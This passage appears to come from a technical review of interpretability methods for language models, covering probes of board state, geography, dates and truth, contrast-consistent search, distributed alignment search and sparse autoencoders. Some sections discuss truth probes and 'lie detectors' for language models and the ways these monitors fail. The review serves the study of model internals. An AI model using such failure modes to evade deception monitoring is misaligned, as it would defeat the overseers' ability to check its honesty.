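| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

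Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. The MLP probe did far better, but an MLP might work out the board by itself from a record of the moves. The result on the random network is evidence against this, because that network also preserves some record of the moves, yet the MLP hardly improved on the linear probe there. The explanation remains possible, since a trained network might store the moves in a form that an MLP can use more easily.

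The interventions gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the MLP predicted a different state for it, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had edited the number of a verb. They edited several layers in a row, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error. Over 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. Over another 1,000 that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have memorised what to play, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

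### "Mine" and "theirs"

Linear probes had done so badly that Li and colleagues concluded the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had done badly because of the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs, or held one of the opponent's. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that an MLP probe achieved with black and white labels.

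To see why the labels matter, suppose one activation is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and another is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black if the two numbers match and white if they differ, which a linear probe can't test because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. It could still tell which squares are empty. If it identified all the empty squares, which make up 53% of the total, and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right 53% + ½ × 47% = 76.5% of the time, close to the 75% in the experiment.

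The worry about probe capacity was therefore partly justified. The MLP had learned something by itself, but only how to translate "mine" and "theirs" into black and white. The hard part is tracking captures, which a weighted sum of activations could hardly do, so the network must have done it. Hewitt and colleagues had argued in 2021 that choosing a linear probe means adopting a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. Othello-GPT did use a linear code, but for "mine" and "theirs", a property the first researchers had not thought of.

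The new probes also allowed a simpler intervention. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 without an edit. Taking many small steps along an MLP probe's gradient may exploit quirks of the probe, and adding one fixed direction is less prone to this.

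One of their baselines is hard to trust. Their linear probe was right only 34% to 37% of the time on a network with random weights, although always answering "empty" would score about 53%, and the earlier study had got more than 70% from a random network. Their conclusion does not depend on this baseline, because it comes from comparing two sets of labels on the same trained network with the same type of probe.

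They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on its legal moves in a layer before the first one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the board still changed its moves late in the game, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to have more than one way of choosing a move. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a property without showing that it relies only on that property.

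The finding has held up in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported that all of them had learned the board layout.

### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether ordinary language models represent real-world locations and dates. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures and for four smaller datasets. They scored the probes by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. For the largest model, *R*² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for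 historical figures, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

Some of their checks concerned the probe's capacity. An MLP raised the score for world places only to 0.93. Other probes were given only the few directions in which the activations vary most, so they had hundreds of times fewer weights. They still put places roughly in order, but gave less accurate coordinates.

Another check addressed the possibility that a model represents only which country a place is in, with one activation per country. A linear probe could then give the activation for France a weight of 46 and the one for Japan 36, their approximate latitudes, and put every town in the middle of its country. The *R*² would be high, but, as Gurnee and Tegmark wrote, "it is only the probe which learns the geometry". The probe would contain a list of countries, just as the probe in the first section's toy example contained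 a list of nouns.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. The error for each place was the share of all places whose predicted position was nearer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries the probe had not seen. The probe tended to put those countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Leaving out whole centuries made almost no difference to the error in predicted dates of death. They called these results "weak evidence" that the model itself represents geography. The evidence was weak because the model might represent larger regions as well as countries, and the probe could combine those too.

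Gurnee and Tegmark wrote, citing Ravichander and colleagues, that a probe's good score does not imply that the model uses the information the probe reads. They therefore looked for single neurons that line up with the probe's directions, found some that track place or date, and edited a few. They considered these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses the information. But the match between a neuron's activity and latitude is still only a correlation, and editing single neurons is a much narrower test than changing a square in a model's representation of the Othello board.

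The main later objection came from a baseline that Gurnee and Tegmark had not run on their own data. They cited a 2021 study in which small language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than fixed word vectors did, but they attributed its results to the size of the models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated their regressions using the average of the ready-made vectors for the words in each name. This gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Vectors that reflect only which words tend to occur together were therefore enough to reach more than half of the original score for places.

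The language models did considerably better, but Barenholtz found that most of their advantage lay in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Every representation was poor at ordering items within a country or century. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which, unlike word vectors, differ for two places with the same name, did as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on years of death. It therefore seems more likely that the probes were detecting group membership, a possibility the original study had raised and only partly answered.

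Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether models learn "superficial statistics" or representations of the real world. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together in text depends mainly on the distance between the places, and this is enough to arrange their vectors like a curved map. If the statistics of text contain a map, researchers cannot tell from a probe's score which of the two a model has learned.

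The disagreement in this exchange was about which property the probes had detected. Nobody thought they had merely memorised the coordinates of thousands of places, because they also worked on places outside the training data. Which property a probe detects soon became the main question in research on truth as well.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe for truth normally needs statements that people have labeled true or false. This is a problem if a model might encode facts that people don't know, or if the labelers share a misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

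For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and stores the model's activations for both. She subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is there. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

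loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make this term 0, so a second term is added that is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. If *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If both are 0.9, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85, or "Yes", in the first example.

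Training does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so the reported accuracy could not fall below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The most promising result came from misleading prompts, which began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS was detecting what the model represented as true rather than what it was about to output. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth.

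### Any feature can satisfy the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this argument fails. Any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, defines a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of this probe's loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, though its answer to every question is *h*. This happens because the loss compares two answers to the same question and doesn't link one question to another.

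A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. Any probe can be made to follow any rule on every question by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever its answer differs from the rule's. In the numerical example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01, but the second falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original loss slightly favours low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias with a symmetrical version of the loss, and proved that the replacement leaves it unchanged.

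The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can compute every rule from a model's activations. Truth could still be the most prominent feature that fits, in which case CCS would find it in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on three language models, along with two general methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and *k*-means clustering. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

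In the first experiment, the model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for all three methods. Principal component analysis and *k*-means instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

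A probe can pick up the final word even though both texts in a pair end with it and the difference between them should cancel it out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explained that a model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "banana", along separate directions. Subtracting the average over all the texts removes only part of this. The remainder points one way for banana questions and the opposite way for shed questions, so a probe that reads it is both consistent and confident.

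The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her verdict on the review, which was chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's verdict regardless of what the review said. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probes might only detect whether the word for her opinion matched the answer at the end, rather than represent her beliefs. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear effect.

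In a subtler version, the model sorted short texts by topic. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt never gave her opinion of the text being sorted. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Principal component analysis and *k*-means mostly gave the right answer. This result is less certain than the others, since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

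The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, and added no deliberate distractor. An instruction to take each question literally changed the accuracy of the probes on Chinchilla, although it should not change the knowledge stored in the model. Finally, CCS agreed with principal component analysis more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Principal component analysis does not use logical consistency, so CCS's special loss probably contributed little to the original results.

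Ordinary logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information about the reviews was still linearly recoverable from the activations. CCS failed because nothing in its training specified which feature to find. Selectivity could not have revealed this problem, because a probe trained without labels cannot memorise them.

Laurito and colleagues partly fixed this by sorting the pairs into clusters with similar activations and subtracting the averages within each cluster, which removed the effect of the random words. In Mistral-7B, the accuracy of CCS with distracting words rose from about 50% to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression. But they wrote that this does not separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem, because a model can predict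 internet text better by tracking what different groups believe, and those beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

Labels do not solve the problem either if truth coincides with something else in the training data. Azaria and Mitchell trained MLP probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject it was not trained on, a reasonable check against memorising. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and also got good results, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts, depending on the layer.

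They then added negations, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated facts, the same kind of probe was right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would mark every negated statement the same as the original and be right about 18% of the time, so the probes' accuracy was between that and chance. They had evidently learned something that usually correlates with truth in simple statements but often with falsehood in negated ones.

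More varied training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, and accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. They agreed that enough examples of negation would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection was that a probe trained on labels can learn any property that matches the labels, and that nobody can list every such property in advance. In a follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they proposed conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief.

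*Truth is Universal* later introduced a classifier designed to work on negated statements too, where earlier probes had failed. The classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

### Is it truth or plausibility?

Marks and Tegmark (2023) addressed these failures in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", including versions with "not", "and" or "or". Before training any probes on Llama-2, they used activation patching to find where the model might store a statement's truth. They replaced the activations for a false statement about Chicago with those for a true one about Toronto, one position and layer at a time. The model's true-or-false output changed most when they replaced activations at a few places, including the full stop at the end of the statement, so they trained their probes on the activations there.

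"The Geometry of Truth" included a useful control for plausibility, its most useful one, because true statements are often more likely text than false ones. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability assigned by the largest Llama-2 was 0.95. Adding "not" changed it to −0.89, because the model still gave the correct translation a high probability after "does not mean". The paper also trained probes on text that made no factual claims, half with a likely last word and half with an unlikely one. These probes did well on the translations without "not" but worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing two numbers were more than 95% accurate on the translations. So the models represented something linked to truth beyond plausibility.

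In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was at first opposite to the direction for their negations. The two were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that smaller models and earlier layers represent cruder properties, such as how closely "Beijing" and "China" are associated. A probe that detects association would do well on plain statements and badly on negated ones, as in the LLaMA 30B experiments. Training on statements together with their opposites cancels out such properties, and the probes they trained this way transferred better.

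They then intervened. The model read a statement about a Spanish word and had to label it TRUE or FALSE. For false statements, they added the probe's direction to the activations and measured *D*, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE:

effect = (*D* for edited false statements − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

If *D* is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the edit raises the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels the edited false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real ones. The researchers also did the reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements. These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, where "difference of averages" means the average activations for true statements minus those for false ones:

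| Training data | Type of probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Number comparisons, both ways | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Number comparisons, both ways | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
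| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three types of probe were about equally accurate on these statements, but editing along their directions had widely different effects. As in amnesic probing, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used the information the probe found. The difference of averages had by far the largest effect, which agrees with what Zou and colleagues found for utility.

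Saphra and Wiegreffe include Marks and Tegmark's paper in their criticism of newer linear probes. The criticism is too harsh about causal evidence, since Marks and Tegmark intervened twice. An intervention shows that the model uses a direction, but researchers need suitable data to find out what the direction represents. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text, which has nothing to do with facts, moved the model's output on false statements 70% of the way to its output on true ones. Marks and Tegmark noted that truth and probability almost coincide for the Spanish statements they edited, so some of the effect of their truth directions could come from making a statement seem more probable. Editing the negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would have been a better test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledged that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate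 being true from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason why language models would learn such a direction. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line. In a model like this, the direction helps with prediction because it indicates what kind of text is likely to follow, which may differ from what the model would treat as true in another context.

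In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 human-checked responses and tested eight probes from earlier work. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

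## Capacity and random baselines in causal methods and sparse autoencoders, 2023–2026

Researchers must find the part of the activations that holds a property before they can edit that property without changing the others. By 2023 the leading method for finding it required training, which again raised the question of what a method learns by itself.

### Learning where to intervene

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). A researcher using DAS starts with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. She then looks for a part of the activations that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables when she swaps its value between two inputs.

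Their smallest example is a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units compute *h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. If the first unit stored the first input, then copying *h*₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the network answer "true". The sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false", because the hidden layer has rotated the inputs by 20 degrees and each unit holds a mixture of both. If the researcher undoes the rotation, replaces the first number with the one from the (1, 1) run and rotates the result back, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

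In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns one by gradient descent. The network's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the rotation until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the two agree. When the researcher swaps a single direction *v* of length 1, the edit is

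*h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*h*) *v*

where *s* is the activations for the other input.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that had learned to tell whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both unmatched. DAS reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. For an algorithm that only stores the first object, DAS stayed near chance, at about 50%, so it could not fit every algorithm to this network.

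In BERT, DAS found what looked like a representation of whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search within the same subspace split it into parts that identified the two words with up to 98% accuracy. As in ELMo's first layer, word identity had looked like something more abstract.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights. It did no better than chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took the experiment as evidence that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". However, the results from the larger networks suggest that it may be able to when a bigger hidden layer gives it more random structure to search.

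Causal methods can have a great deal of capacity when applied to language models. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries. They told Alpaca to say yes only if a price fell within a given range, which it did correctly 85% of the time. An algorithm that checks the price against the lower limit reached 90% interchange accuracy. One based on the midpoint of the range reached 70%, and one that stores the range as a whole reached 72%.

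Reviewers asked how to interpret these percentages, so Wu and colleagues repeated the search on an untrained model of the same size. The results ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. DAS could make the untrained network output "dog" or "give" as well as "yes" or "no", but it had not found directions that determined when the network output "yes" and when it output "no".

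The trained and untrained models differed most in whether the directions DAS found worked on new kinds of input. In Alpaca, accuracy was 95% on a price range that DAS had not trained on and 83% when irrelevant text came before the question. In the untrained model, accuracy fell to 0% on all such tests.

### A control task for interventions

A year later, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a control into the comparison of methods. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks made of sentence pairs, such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Each method learns one direction from 400 examples. The researchers then swap that direction between the two sentences and measure the effect on the next word:

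effect = log [ *p*(is) / *p*(are) × *p*′(are) / *p*′(is) ]

where *p* is the probability before the swap and *p*′ the probability after it. If the model gives "is" 80% and "are" 10%, and the swap reverses these figures, the effect is log(8 × 8) ≈ 4.2.

For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give". The sentences still differ in the same way, but the network has no reason to follow a singular subject with "dog". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. The idea comes from Hewitt and Liang, who used random labels to measure how well a probe can memorise words. The "dog" and "give" control instead measures how well a method can force an output that the network would never connect with the input.

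They tested language models from the Pythia family. These are the results for two sizes, averaged over all the tasks:

| Method | Effect, 1 billion parameters | Selectivity, 1 billion | Effect, 6.9 billion | Selectivity, 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of averages | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
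| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has nearly three times the raw effect of a linear probe, but its selectivity is lower in every model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS is the only method in the table that trains on the network's output, so its training can favor whatever direction produces the desired word. The probe's selectivity is higher than its effect, which can only happen if its direction sometimes moved the control words the wrong way.

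Selectivity has the same limitation here as it had for probes. A large effect on the control words "dog" and "give" means that a large effect on "is" and "are" is weak evidence by itself. It does not prove that the direction for "is" and "are" is spurious, because DAS learns a new direction for the control. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS had an effect on a Pythia model at the start of training, before it could have learned any grammar.

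In this table, logistic regression does slightly better than the difference of averages, although it influenced models far less in the earlier experiments on utility and truth. This may be because Arora and colleagues tuned the logistic regression and swapped values between sentences instead of adding a direction.

### An illusion, or a fact about the network?

A direction can change the output as intended even if the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* using a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit carries the input but does not affect the output. The second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed. Only the third passes the input to the output.

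Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and the researcher swaps in values from a run on 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Swapping either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is zero in both runs. But if she swaps along the diagonal between them, *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0), the edit adds (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit has used the difference in the first unit to change the second, activating a pathway that the network never uses. A training procedure that rewards the right output would still score this direction highly.

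They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word. They studied how the model represents which of the two names came first. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 passes this information through its residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP layers, blocks with their own hidden units, seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream and one among the hidden units of an MLP layer. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name, in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

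| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, as expected if the direction worked like the diagonal in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLP layers. The layer they studied has 3,072 hidden units but writes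 only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they argued that the test would also reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal, and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that a swap along this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count the genuine direction as an illusion.

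This calculation uses the shortened vector as it is. The test that Makelov and colleagues describe uses the whole line the vector lies on, so the vector has to be rescaled to length 1, which makes the output 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. The false diagonal then also passes, because a single output depends on the hidden units along only one line. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden units would make the diagonal the genuine direction. They add that the distinction means more in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

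Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They regard reversing 4.2% of answers as finding nothing, because GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They also point out that log-odds can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds halve but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so three like this one would together reverse it. In another experiment, on recalling facts, they had trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer.

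The two groups agree on the practical result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that works only when someone intervenes on it. Wu and colleagues consider it a discovery about the network's structure. They may be right, but it would still mislead a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

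### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, so it assumes that the network stores each variable along straight lines. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function, not just a rotation, then almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

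The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that, for any given answer, each layer has some activations that produce it. It also requires a countable set of inputs and enough neurons. Under these conditions the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify both inputs in a swap and set the network's activations to ones that produce the algorithm's answer. Pimentel, who supervised the work, had used the same property in 2020 to argue that activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

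The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that the maps also fitted networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small invertible neural network. On the matching-pairs task, this map reached over 80% interchange accuracy in a network with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, it reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's progress much more closely.

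These scores came from new sentences, so the maps had not simply memorised their training examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training data. Similarly, a probe that has memorised a list of nouns fails on new words, and Wu and colleagues' random network had failed when the prompt changed. In all three cases, testing on suitably different data exposes the problem without requiring researchers to decide how complex a method should be allowed to be.

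Sutter and colleagues compare their dilemma to the dispute over probes, and write that it "was never solved by the probing literature". They suggest using linear maps if there is reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity, as *Pareto Probing* had proposed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, which gives some support for linear maps. However, small recurrent networks do store variables nonlinearly, and researchers who search with rotations, which are linear, are unlikely to find such a case in larger models.

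### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to avoid these problems because they need neither labels nor an algorithm to test. They start from the idea that a network represents many more concepts than it has activations, with only a few present at once. An SAE turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers, *z*, called latents, and then tries to rebuild *h* from them:

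*z* = relu(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)  and  *ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

Each column of *W*_d is a direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*z*_j|

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most latents at zero. For a model with 2,304 activations per token, the dictionary might have 73,728 directions. To find out what a latent represents, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model describe what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent, and its success is the interpretability score.

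In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against a random-network baseline. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for trained and random models had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction errors. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, and the interpretability scores fell to near chance.

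The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs similarly retained information about their input words. A latent that responds only to "dog" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its behaviour well, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues did find a wider gap in interpretability scores between trained and random models when the models were small, and earlier work on single-layer models had also separated the two. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random ones. The SAEs had therefore found something learned in training that the standard score could not detect.

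In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction did not reliably make an SAE more useful. They illustrate why with an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every input perfectly by storing a separate direction for each, but it would be a lookup table, like the toy network that only identifies words. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

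### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

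With real activations nobody knows the true directions, so they compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. In one, the dictionary consisted of random directions that never changed. In another, each direction could move away from its random starting point only until the cosine of the angle between them reached 0.8, about 37 degrees. These are the main results for ordinary SAEs and for the version with limited movement, all on scales where 1 is best:

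| Test | Ordinary SAE | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and sparing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling these SAEs "random" overstates how little they had learned. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 activations are almost always nearly perpendicular. A direction that is allowed to turn by 37 degrees can go from being perpendicular to a useful direction to having a cosine of 0.6 with it, far more than chance would give. The completely fixed dictionary is a stricter baseline, and the gap there was larger, with figures of 0.58 for reconstruction and between 0.57 and 0.62 for editing facts. Even in that baseline, training still determined when the latents were active.

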